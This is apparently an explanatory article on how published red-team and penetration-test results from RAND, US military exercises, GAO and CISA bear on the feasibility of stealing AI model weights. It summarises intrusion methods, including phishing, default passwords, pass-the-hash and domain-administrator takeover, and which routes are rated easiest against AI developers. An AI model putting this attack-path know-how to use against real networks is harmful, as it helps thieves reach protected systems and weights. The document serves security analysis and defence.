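# What red-team and penetration-test results show about how feasible it is to steal AI model weights

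## What do the feasibility ratings for weight theft claim?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer produces them by training the model on very large amounts of data, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. Many AI companies keep their weights private, and how hard they are to steal now matters for national security as well as for business.

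Evidence about that difficulty comes from expert opinion and from authorised break-ins. RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, collected expert opinion in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 methods of attack and rates how likely five classes of attacker are to succeed with each. Governments and companies have long ordered teams to attack their own networks, buildings, voting machines and banks, and some have published how often the teams got in. Few of those targets held AI weights, but many of the methods are the same. How useful the comparison is depends on how closely what the teams tried matches what the experts rated, and the ratings carry several conditions that a reader of the table alone would miss.

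### Why weights are worth stealing

Training a leading model costs far more than running it. RAND cited a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with a running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. These figures are more than two years old, but the large gap between them is what matters. A thief doesn't have to pay for the data, research or training, only for the computing needed to run the finished model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because more employees have to know it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights file.

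Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion RAND study, that stolen weights give a thief a working capability at once, while a stolen training method is valuable only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use it.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a bulk copy is easier to notice than a leaked document, and a company can confine them to a small number of servers. But the company usually has to serve the model to customers over the internet, so it can't just disconnect those servers. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a top model, and arguably two, based on press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

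### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and covert tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a system the owner specifies, such as a web application or an office network. It usually lasts days or weeks, and the defenders often know it is under way. The testers report the flaws they found and how much access each one gave them.

In a red-team exercise, the owner instead sets a goal, and the team pursues it as a real adversary would. At an AI company, the goal might be to copy a particular file from a particular cluster of machines. The team picks its own route, and the defenders usually do not know about the exercise, so it also shows whether anyone notices the attack. If the team imitates the known methods of a specific attacker, such as a named criminal group, specialists call the exercise adversary emulation.

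A covert test is an unannounced attempt to get a person or object past physical security. For example, an inspector might try to carry a dummy weapon through a checkpoint, or a stranger might try to follow an employee through a data-centre door.

These tests produce different kinds of results. A penetration test may find forty flaws without showing whether any of them leads to the asset worth stealing. A red-team exercise shows whether the team achieved a stated goal, which is closer to what the experts rated, but it is expensive and an organisation may run only one. Covert tests are cheap enough to repeat many times, so they can produce a success rate, though usually for one barrier rather than a whole operation.

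In reports of such tests, the test team is the group that carries out the attack. The rules of engagement are the written limits on what the team may do, to whom and for how long. Initial access is the first foothold inside the target's network. In an assumed breach, the owner grants that foothold at the start to save the time a real attacker would spend getting it. The break-in rate is the share of tests in which the team reached its stated goal. It is meaningful only if the goal is named, because "the team got in" could mean that the team obtained a guest Wi-Fi password or took full control of every machine.

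### How RAND arrived at its scores

RAND uses "attack vector" to mean a distinct method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Its 38 vectors fall into nine categories and range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it had a documented real-world success, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

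RAND interviewed 32 experts: 6 government national security staff specialising in information security, 6 prominent security specialists from industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (8 of them in security), 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and 2 specialists in insider threats. The experts first gave estimates on a five-point scale. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, repeated this step, and finally held in-person workshops where the experts could argue with one another.

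Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were mistaken. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes each published score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a mathematical average. This procedure is sensible for a small group of busy people, but a score that nobody challenged may rest on few opinions, and the tentative scores the experts saw may have anchored their answers. The table doesn't show how much the experts' views varied or how many experts contributed to each score.

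RAND also discarded opinions that existing evidence directly contradicted. It gives the example of an expert who calls an attack vector infeasible for a class of attacker when several attackers of that class have already used it. This rule probably raises feasibility scores more often than it lowers them. A few known successes can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, but failed attacks seldom become known, so almost no public evidence could refute a claim that an attack is easy.

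The experts differed little on digital vectors, such as software flaws and stolen credentials, but a great deal on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual routes into networks. They also agreed more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two stronger ones. Small test teams resemble the weaker classes, so their results can be checked against scores on which the experts mostly agreed, but covert tests concern physical access, where the scores varied widely.

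### The five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it, so a low-priority attempt by a capable criminal group counts as OC2. The figures mark the rough upper end of each class, and each class includes the abilities of those below it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
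|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
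| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

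The classes are unevenly spaced, and between OC2 and OC3 the budget grows a hundredfold and the staff tenfold. A test team of a few specialists working for weeks or months usually falls into one of these two classes, and "modestly resourced team" is a convenient name for any team whose people, time and money fit within either. OC3 is unusual because it includes both an outside gang and a disgruntled senior researcher. RAND grouped them because defending well against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

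RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that match the classes. An SL1 system can likely thwart OC1, an SL2 system most OC2 efforts, an SL3 system OC3, and an SL4 system most OC4 operations. RAND defines SL5 more tentatively, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the concrete measures that the experts considered the minimum for that level.

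### What a single score asserts

A feasibility rating is a number from 1 to 5 that represents an operation's chance of success. A 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40, a 3 means 40 to 60, a 4 means 60 to 80, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Each rating applies to one operation that uses one vector against one target. RAND notes that many attempts raise the overall odds. For example, if ten independent operations each had a 20 percent chance, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The true figure is probably lower because attempts on the same company are not independent, since a defence that stops one attacker may also stop the next. Even so, a score of 1 does not mean that a company with many potential attackers is safe.

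RAND gave the experts definitions so that they would all answer the same question. The target is an average technology company with security equivalent to SL1. SL1 includes multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), best-effort encryption of the weights, commercial security software, fairly regular updates and basic training for new employees. The scores are estimates of the chance that an attack succeeds despite these ordinary precautions, so an AI developer with stronger defences should expect lower ones.

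If an attack vector consists of overcoming one specific defence, RAND assumes that the target has that defence. For example, breaking through physical hardware security scores 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 across the five classes, but those scores apply only to a company that has installed such hardware.

An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. In RAND's example, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count unless it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 4 for a vector therefore does not mean a 60 to 80 percent chance of theft. Multiplying the scores along a chain of steps does not give the chance of theft either. RAND's estimate for each vector already includes the attacker's ability to carry out the other attacks it requires, so multiplying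 would count some of the difficulty twice.

The last condition is motive. The score combines the chance that the weakness exists, the attacker's ability to exploit it, and the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the cost and the risk. Armed break-in scores 1 for OC3, a class that includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, and rises to 4 only for OC5. The score of 1 may partly reflect groups that could storm a building but would not do so to steal model weights. A test team has the owner's permission and does not fear prison, so its results provide evidence about weakness and ability but almost none about willingness. A rating could therefore be accurate for real attackers even if testers break in more often than it suggests.

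RAND defines the scores in its table in two inconsistent ways. In the note beneath the table, a score is the likelihood that a "single arbitrary actor" of the class succeeds against an arbitrary target, but in the box explaining the scores, they represent the actor in the class who is most capable of performing that attack. The first is an average and the second a maximum, and the gap between them is widest in OC3. Direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 3 there, which is easy to believe of an employee with a badge but hard to believe of a gang on another continent. If the score is an average, a fair sample of OC3-sized test teams should succeed about as often as it predicts, whereas outside teams could fail most of the time without contradicting a maximum. The box is the better guide, because RAND gave its definitions to the experts during the discussions. A high break-in rate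 in tests can therefore show that a score is too low, while a low rate may show only that the team was not the best suited of its class.

### One row read in full: social engineering

Social engineering means manipulating employees into actions that enable an attack. It covers mass phishing emails and messages written for one victim. RAND scores it 3, 4, 5, 5, 5.

According to the ratings, an amateur with several days and $1,000 has a 40 to 60 percent chance of getting closer to the weights by deceiving someone at an average technology company. A competent professional working alone for several weeks has a 60 to 80 percent chance. Ten experienced criminals have a chance above 80 percent, which is the highest rating, so a crime syndicate and the most capable state in the world are rated the same in this row.

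Feasibility ratings this high are consistent with a company already using multifactor authentication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that slightly more advanced deception can get past the most common forms of it. RAND's benchmarks include hardware security keys for access to the weights, and security tools for email, only from SL2, so the rated target need not have either.

Suppose a test team sends a false login page to 500 employees and 60 of them enter their passwords. By RAND's definition, the attack in this row succeeds if one of those accounts belongs to an engineer who can log in to the training cluster, even if the team hasn't copied anything yet. It fails if none of the accounts brings the team closer to the weights, however many employees entered their passwords. Published phishing statistics usually report the 60 in 500, which doesn't measure whether the attack succeeded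 by this definition.

RAND marks the row with an asterisk, which it uses for attacks whose nature could change very rapidly. The six other rows with an asterisk are password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors.

The amateur scores in this row seem to conflict with the definition of SL1, and the same problem affects other rows. An SL1 system can, by definition, likely thwart amateurs, yet amateurs score above 1 against the rated SL1 system on ten of the 38 vectors, and reach 3 on three of them (social engineering, unpatched software and exposed credentials). This is mostly because an attack can count as a success if it takes the amateur a step towards the weights, even if they never reach them. But RAND also concedes that SL1 is not enough for reliable security "against all but the most trivial attackers", which is a weaker claim than the definition of the level.

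### Why the line between 1 and 2 matters most

RAND used the scores to help decide which security level each protective measure belongs in. A measure against an attack vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, a software flaw that its vendor does not know about or has not fixed, scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so measures against it start at SL2. Slipping past physical access controls scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so on the scores alone, measures against it would start at SL4.

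Under this rule, whether a vector is rated 4 or 5 makes no difference to the benchmarks, but whether it is rated 1 or 2 can move a costly measure up or down a whole level. In the table, ten vectors are rated above 1 for amateurs. Five more first exceed 1 at OC2, fourteen at OC3 (a level within reach of a well-funded test team), eight at OC4, and only military takeover at OC5. RAND adjusted the benchmarks in repeated consultation with the experts rather than applying the rule mechanically, partly because measures interact and partly because it wanted several layers of defence in case one failed.

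RAND counts eight vectors in its text that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, but says in its summary that only states can manage "about a dozen". The table has nine. Leaving out military takeover, which still scores 1 at OC4, gives eight. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reminder that the scores are rough.

It is also hard to show that the true chance of success is below 20 percent. If it were exactly 20 percent, a team that made ten independent attempts would still fail every time in about 11 percent of cases. It takes fourteen failures in a row to bring that probability under 5 percent, and few organisations commission fourteen comparable red-team exercises. Successes are more informative, provided that the targets are typical and the goal matches RAND's definition of success. If the true chance were 20 percent, at least three of five attempts would succeed only about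 6 percent of the time.

### Has RAND revised the scores?

The 2024 scores describe feasibility at the time, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues does not update them. It instead rates the feasibility of stealing algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, through 44 vectors. The researchers describe their framework as an extension of the earlier one, and they reprint its definitions of the attacker classes and security levels unchanged. Their method differs, however. Twenty experts judged each vector feasible or not, and the researchers aggregated these yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A 4 on this scale reflects how many experts said yes, not a 60 to 80 percent chance of success.

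The new scores would be hard to use as a check on the old ones in any case, because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full results contains no scores. It covers the separation of sensitive information inside a company. In their summary, they report that the experts thought several vectors feasible even for amateurs, including social engineering, exposed credentials and misconfigured systems. This agrees in direction with the 2024 table, where amateurs score 3, 3 and 2 on these vectors, though the two sets of ratings are for different assets.

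## What have military exercises shown since Eligible Receiver 97?

RAND's experts estimated how often attacks would succeed. The US military has tried similar attacks on its own networks and weapons since at least 1997, including exploiting unpatched software and using exposed credentials, which RAND thinks even amateurs can often do. The military's test teams usually got in. But most of the results are public only as summary judgements, and some accounts of the best-known exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, present a simulated attack as a real one.

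### Who attacked in 1997, and under what rules

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, used the Eligible Receiver exercises to test how the Department of Defense handled a crisis. The 1997 exercise ran without advance notice from 9 to 13 June. It was the first large exercise to test the response to an attack on information networks, according to the Joint Chiefs' declassified briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*.

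A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, played forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that wanted to make Washington change its policies towards their countries. A blue team from several agencies advised the network defenders on how to respond. Martelle (2018) pieced together these roles in *Eligible Receiver 97* from declassified documents and an NSA video.

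The red team had about 30 computer specialists, according to a 1999 Los Angeles Times report, *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*. They bought laptops in local stores, downloaded their software from the internet and attacked only unclassified government systems. The rules also excluded zero-days, according to Security Magazine, which interviewed two former NSA officials for the exercise's twentieth anniversary. One of them, the lawyer Richard Marshall, had to persuade the Attorney General and the top lawyers of the NSA and the Pentagon that the exercise would not break the law or bring down the internet.

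Accounts differ on how long the team needed. The Los Angeles Times gives less than three months, while SC Magazine, summarising the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, gives four days. The longer figure probably includes reconnaissance before the exercise week.

The NSA team falls between OC3 and OC4 in RAND's attacker categories. Its three months and ordinary laptops fit OC3, but its thirty people were three times the staff of an OC3 operation and less than a third of OC4's. The team probably had more skill than a typical criminal group, though the rules kept it from using the NSA's best tools.

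### What the team reached

The red team's priority targets were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, four military commands (Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations) and the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the military. According to the Joint Chiefs' briefing, the team used commonly available hacking tools to break into many computer systems, change and remove data, and interrupt email and telephone service.

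Security Magazine reports that the team took control of computers at Pacific Command and gained root access (full administrative control) on more than 35 government networks. According to Kaplan, the team entered the National Military Command Center on the first day, and many of the systems it compromised required no login or had very simple passwords.

*Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted set of Department of Defense slides from the weeks after the exercise, supports the claim that these intrusions were real. It lists technical briefings or assistance visits to all six priority targets between 23 June and 3 July. By then, the NSA had passed 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that runs the department's networks. Systems were still being restored, which would have been unnecessary if the attacks had taken place only on paper.

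Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the team had the defenders "on the run by the third day" and used only about 30 percent of what it could have used. Martelle found both remarks in the NSA video. Abernethy and the team's leader, Michael Sare, later campaigned to declassify the exercise because they wanted it to serve as a warning, so the 30 percent figure is best read as a participant's impression.

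Intrusion detection systems gave the defenders little protection. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the department had little ability to detect or assess an attack, no structure for coordinating its defence, and a decision process too slow for the speed of the attacks. It was also losing technical staff as its networks became more important, according to the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021). In observation reports that the National Security Archive has published, a Marine general who took part described how hard it was to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country, which determined whether the police or the military should respond.

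### Did the team take over power grids?

The Los Angeles Times reported that the red team secretly penetrated computers that control electrical grids in Los Angeles, Washington and other cities, and broke into networks that direct emergency calls. The Joint Chiefs' briefing contradicts this, because it marks the exercise's attack on national infrastructure "Simulated" and its attack on defence networks "Actual".

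In the simulated part, the attackers entered power systems through industrial control equipment and disrupted the 911 emergency system by overloading telephone lines. The planners used public sources and based the scenario on weaknesses they had judged to be real. Their map shows nine places, including Chicago and Oahu but not Washington. Security Magazine likewise describes this part as a tabletop game that created events for the rest of the exercise.

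The briefing is the better source because the Joint Chiefs, who ran the exercise, used the briefing to warn how exposed the country's networks were. They therefore had a strong reason to mention a real break-in at a power company. The Los Angeles Times report also includes doubts from John Gilligan, who directed information technology at the Department of Energy. He said that reaching the computers that control the grid takes hard work, and that a devastating attack would need a lot of inside information.

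Slides written for the players may have caused some of the confusion. They describe attacks that moved from civil to military targets and spread from the continental United States to Pacific Command. Anyone who reads the copy at the National Security Archive without knowing the scenario could mistake the civil attacks for real ones.

The exercise therefore showed that the team could break into defence networks. It did not test whether the team could also have cut off power to cities; that conclusion was inferred from assessed weaknesses. It is less clear whether a third part, involving a hijacked ship and hostages at satellite tracking stations, was acted out. Martelle says the hijacking was acted out at sea, but also says the slides about it describe entirely fictional events.

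SC Magazine also overstates the result when it says the NSA hacked the department's "entire network", since the team left classified systems alone. Those systems generally had no connection to the outside world, so the exercise doesn't show how hard they were to reach. The figure of more than 35 networks doesn't give a break-in rate, because no account reports how many networks the team tried and failed to enter.

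### Two teenagers repeat part of the result

Real intruders soon confirmed some of the findings. From 1 to 26 February 1998, attackers broke into military computers across the United States and as far away as Okinawa, in an incident the department named Solar Sunrise. They used a well-known flaw in Solaris, an operating system for servers. According to the Joint Chiefs' briefing, they probed a server for the flaw, used it to enter, planted a program to gather data, and returned later to collect the data. They obtained many network passwords this way.

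On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. They may have had a foreign mentor, and Israeli police arrested a suspect in March. The Joint Chiefs judged the boys' tools only moderately sophisticated. Two teenagers working for less than four weeks rank at roughly OC2, unless the mentor did much of the work. The case is also evidence about willingness, because the boys had no permission and risked prosecution. However, they damaged no systems or data, and the networks they entered were unclassified and handled matters such as transport, pay and medical records.

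Neither case fairly tests RAND's scores for a present-day technology company, because a network with missing passwords and known flaws falls well short of SL1, the security level those scores assume. The two cases do show that ordinary tools are enough against a poorly maintained network, even a military superpower's.

The department responded mainly by reorganising. It set up a round-the-clock watch and installed intrusion detection at important points in its networks. In December 1998 it created its first joint command for network defence, a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

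### Small teams with free tools

Fifteen years later, the military's red teams were still winning easily. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) presents the conclusions of a task force of 24 advisers to the Secretary of Defense, who heard more than 50 briefings in 18 months. The task force found that red teams using tools from the internet were "very successful at defeating our systems". Small teams with little time typically disrupted exercises so much that the organisers had to reset them and continue without the cyberattack.

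The board describes these teams as a few smart people working for a few days, which is within OC2 or the lower end of OC3. But their goal was to disrupt military operations, so their results are a poor guide to how feasible theft is. For example, a team that shuts down an email server may ruin an exercise without getting any closer to a protected file.

The board's finding is a summary judgement rather than a count of exercises won and lost. The task force looked for ways to measure security that could guide the department's spending, and found none in use there or in industry. It argued that a properly executed defence can stop attackers who mainly exploit known flaws. On that view, the red teams won with methods the department should have been able to stop, and their success is evidence of poorly maintained defences as much as of skill.

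The classified systems that Eligible Receiver left out may not have been safe. The board also reports that in 2008 an infected flash drive led to a significant compromise of classified military networks.

### How quickly testers took control of weapon systems

The most detailed public findings come from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO staff read reports of cybersecurity tests done between 2012 and 2017 on weapon systems under development. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could endanger the weapon's mission.

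In one test, a two-person team gained initial access to a weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found working passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults after installing commercial software. On one system, a regular user could read an administrator's password from unencrypted internal traffic.

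A team of two people working for a day has modest resources. GAO found that the teams used "nascent to moderate" techniques on a four-step Pentagon scale that runs from attackers with almost no organised ability to advanced ones who can sustain complex operations for a long time. "Moderate" includes customised malicious software, so this range corresponds roughly to OC1 through OC3. Some programme officials complained that testers had received more information and access than a real attacker would have, so the one-hour figure does not show that two outsiders without that help could have done the same.

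A Pentagon test official also warned GAO against reading much into such times, since a determined adversary could spend months or years on a target. The warning also applies to RAND's ratings, which give an OC2 attacker several weeks, so breaking a password in nine seconds rather than nine hours doesn't change the score.

In the result closest to weight theft, a team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data from a weapon system. A leading model's weights are at least ten times as large. GAO does not say how sensitive the data was or whether anyone noticed the transfer.

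One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice despite being deliberately "noisy". A third team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion detection software correctly flagged the testers, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. Some operators did notice an attack and tried to block the team, but the team easily got around them.

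Programmes did not always fix known flaws. One had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same ones to take control. The programme's officials said they had a solution but had not applied it because of a contractor's error.

Some systems did better. One kept out remote users satisfactorily but failed against insiders and "near-siders", meaning people without an account who can get physically close to the equipment, such as visitors on a ship tour. Of the attackers in OC3, this system would have stopped a remote gang but not an insider.

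GAO's "nearly all" is the share of systems with serious vulnerabilities, so it can't be used as a break-in rate. GAO does not give the share of tests in which a team gained full control, and it did not name the assessments it had read, to keep its report unclassified. The systems were still in development, so their makers could fix some flaws before the weapons entered service. Many tests lasted only days or weeks, a limit that real attackers don't face.

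### Have the defenders improved?

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests, and its annual reports contain the best evidence of progress. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report* describes improvements in some network defences in fiscal year 2017, alongside persistent flaws in software patching. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reports that a year later red teams were finding it harder to break into the department's networks. DOT&E called the improvements encouraging but estimated that they were not outpacing the growing abilities of potential adversaries.

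That finding rests on 50 tests with military commands and services and nearly 70 other events, according to MeriTalk. About 120 events in a year would be plenty to estimate a break-in rate, even if only a fraction of them were comparable. But "more difficulty" is a summary judgement, which could describe a fall in the rate from 95 percent to 90 as well as a fall from 95 to 50.

Overstretched red teams could also make defenders look better than they are. DOT&E relies on red teams from the armed services to play hostile states, which RAND would place in OC4 or OC5. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, its review for fiscal year 2021, described these teams as stretched thin by high demand. DOT&E repeated the concern for 2022, when shortages of staff and resources still limited how well it could test defences against a team playing a state. The teams therefore probably had fewer resources than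 an OC4 attacker, so their failures would be weak evidence about whether a real state would fail.

DOT&E's 2022 review, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, covers 49 assessments and gives a more specific reason for optimism. Some commands had begun to adopt "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting whatever is already inside. DOT&E found that even partial adoption could improve protection if well-trained, experienced defenders were in charge. Zero trust matters for AI developers because it addresses the weakness that GAO's testers exploited most freely, the ease of moving through a system after initial access. The finding is again a judgement, and the review does not show how much less often the red teams succeeded.

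DOT&E reported that fairly simple cyberattacks delivered by radio signal caused critical disruptions to missions in fiscal year 2023. The reported effect was again disruption rather than theft. Still, an unusual route into a network worked here without advanced means, and such routes are among the subjects on which RAND's experts disagreed most.

The newest edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), calls for designed experiments and for statistical methods that combine data from separate tests, which could turn scattered results into a rate. The cyber assessment programme is still running and now also works with US Cyber Command on the networks the command uses for its own operations. DOT&E did not yet have enough test data to judge how well one large part of these networks, the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, would withstand an attack.

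## How often do US government testers get into public and infrastructure networks?

The military has published mostly general judgements about its test teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps US civilian agencies and infrastructure operators protect their networks, publishes percentages for the methods its testers used to get in. For fiscal year 2023, which ended that September, it reported 41 percent for valid accounts (working usernames and passwords) and 26 percent for phishing links.

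These figures are almost certainly each method's share of successful entries, not the rate at which testers got in, although CISA has called them success rates. A method's share can fall even as testers succeed with it more often, which seems to have happened between 2021 and 2023.

### Two weeks, on request and free of charge

CISA runs what it calls risk and vulnerability assessments for federal civilian agencies, selected state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and high-priority public and private infrastructure operators. The US Coast Guard runs similar assessments on maritime infrastructure, and the yearly figures for 2022 and 2023 combine both agencies' results. Organisations have to request an assessment, so the sample is not random, although CISA orders its waiting list so that no sector takes a disproportionate share.

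CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022), a fact sheet for prospective clients, describes one week of external testing and one week of internal testing. In external testing, the team attacks from outside the network, usually over the internet. Internal testing starts from a connection inside the network, so it is similar to an assumed breach.

The team can attack the network, web applications and wireless connections, dial phone numbers to find forgotten modems, and send employees phishing emails. It also checks operating system and database settings against industry standards. CISA and the client agree on the scope beforehand, so an assessment may not include every test. The client receives a report within ten days. *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment*, an older brochure from NCATS, the Homeland Security team that then ran the programme, describes the same two-week assessment, plus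 a follow-up on repairs at 180 days.

The fact sheet does not give a team size. An OC2 attacker is a lone professional with several weeks, and a few specialists could do as much in the teams' two weeks. Unless the teams are unusually large, they count as modestly resourced.

According to CISA's (2024) analysis of the 2023 assessments, the testers also avoid using malware, interrupting operations, and taking out large amounts of data. They look for the easiest way in rather than imitating a particular adversary. The assessments are therefore closer to penetration tests than to red-team exercises, and CISA runs its long covert exercises separately.

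### From one password to the whole network

CISA illustrates its 2023 results with a sample attack path of eleven steps. The path combines methods that worked in different assessments, so it does not describe what happened to any one client.

The testers first get access to a working account. They may trick an employee into typing a password into a fake login page linked from an email, or log in to an administrator account whose default password nobody changed. A former employee's account works just as well if nobody deleted it.

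The team then runs commands on the machine it has reached, often with tools built into the operating system. It keeps its access by continuing to use the account. Because the team logs in with an employee's real password, its activity looks much like the employee's to defenders.

An ordinary account usually gives access to only a small part of the network, so the team looks for an administrator's account. Its password may be a default, easy to guess, or written into a program. The team also lists users and shared folders, and searches for more stored passwords. Windows networks keep passwords in a scrambled form called a hash, and they sometimes accept the hash in place of the password. A team that copies an administrator's hash from one machine can move to others without learning the password. This was the most common way teams moved between machines in 2023.

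The most valuable account is the domain administrator's, which controls accounts and machines across a Windows network. With that access, the team can collect files, most often from shared drives, and send them out over the hidden connection it already uses to control compromised machines. CISA's testers send out only modest amounts of data, so the assessments do not show whether defenders would notice terabytes of model weights leaving.

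CISA's main lesson from 2023 is that an attacker who obtains a few passwords early can use them at several later steps. Capable states use the same approach. In one confirmed case, Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, entered a water utility's network with an administrator's password. Over nine months, far longer than the testers had, it used methods like theirs to move to several servers, obtain more passwords and copy data.

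### The yearly figures

The series starts with fiscal 2019, for which CISA analysed 44 assessments, according to Security Magazine's *CISA releases FY2019 Risk Vulnerability Assessment Infographic* (2020). The table's later rows give the top two routes of initial access in each edition.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Leading route | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44 | – | – |
| 2020 | 37 | Phishing links, 49% | Public-facing applications and valid accounts, 11.8% each |
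| 2021 | 112 | Valid accounts, 51.5% | Phishing links, 36.0% |
| 2022 | 121 | Valid accounts, 54% | Phishing links, about a third |
| 2023 | 143 | Valid accounts, 41.28% | Phishing links, 26.30% |

Attacks on public-facing applications (software anyone can reach over the internet) made up 11.8 percent of successful entries in 2020, according to CISA (2021), and 1 percent in 2022, according to Cybersecurity Dive. RAND's experts thought even amateurs had a 40 to 60 percent chance of success against unpatched software. The low 2022 figure does not contradict this, because a tester who can log in with a default password has no need to attack a server and risk crashing it.

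The fiscal 2023 edition came out in September 2024. In July 2025, the programme's web page, CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, still listed it as the newest and invited organisations to schedule an assessment. CISA's *Cyber Assessments* describes the reports as annual, but the 2023 edition appeared almost a year after the fiscal year ended, so the lack of a 2024 edition by July 2025 did not yet suggest that publication had stopped.

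### Success rates or shares of the successes?

CISA gives conflicting definitions of its percentages for fiscal year 2023. Its infographic, *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results*, defines each percentage as a method's success rate across 145 assessments. Its written analysis counts 143 assessments and attributes 41 percent of successful attempts to valid accounts.

The two publications for 2021 conflict in the same way. According to CISA's infographic, *FY21 RVA Results*, testers used valid accounts to gain initial access in 51.5 percent of assessments. The written analysis (CISA 2022) gives the figure as 51 percent of successful attempts.

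Journalists have interpreted the results differently. Dark Reading's *CISA Analysis Reveals Successful Attack Techniques of FY2020* (2021) reported that phishing links worked in 49 percent of assessments, while Cybersecurity Dive treated a 2022 figure as a share of all the attacks studied. The Record's *CISA* presented a result from authorised tests as a claim about real attackers, reporting that valid accounts played a part in more than half of all cyberattacks on government agencies and infrastructure organisations.

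The percentages in the initial-access column are shares of a single total, since they add up to about 100 for both 2021 and 2023. The 2023 percentages are 41.28, 26.30, 9.48, 6.42, 6.12, 4.89 and 2.75, plus 2.77 for five rare methods combined. They add up to 100.01 because of rounding. The eight percentages for 2021 add up to exactly 100.

Success rates could add up to well above or below 100%. An assessment in which the team got in with both a default password and a phishing link would count towards two rates, and one in which the team never got in would count towards none.

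The individual percentages must be shares of the successes, because they also don't fit the number of assessments. Three of the rare methods in 2023 are listed at 0.31 percent each, but a single assessment out of 145 would be 0.69 percent. The 51.5 percent listed for 2021 isn't possible with 112 assessments, since 57 of them would be 50.9 percent and 58 would be 51.8 percent.

### How many assessments ended with access?

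CISA's 2023 analysis does not give the share of assessments in which the team gained no access, and its infographics list only successes. But the percentages are precise enough to work out how many successes there were. If 0.31 percent represents a single success in 2023, 327 is the only total for which every percentage in the column corresponds to a whole number of successes. The same method gives 136 successes for 2021. For 2020, the smallest total that fits the four percentages in CISA's analysis is 51.

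| Fiscal year | Assessments | Successful entries (inferred) | Through valid accounts | Through phishing links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37 | 51 | 6 | 25 |
| 2021 | 112 | 136 | 70 | 49 |
| 2023 | 143 | 327 | 135 | 86 |

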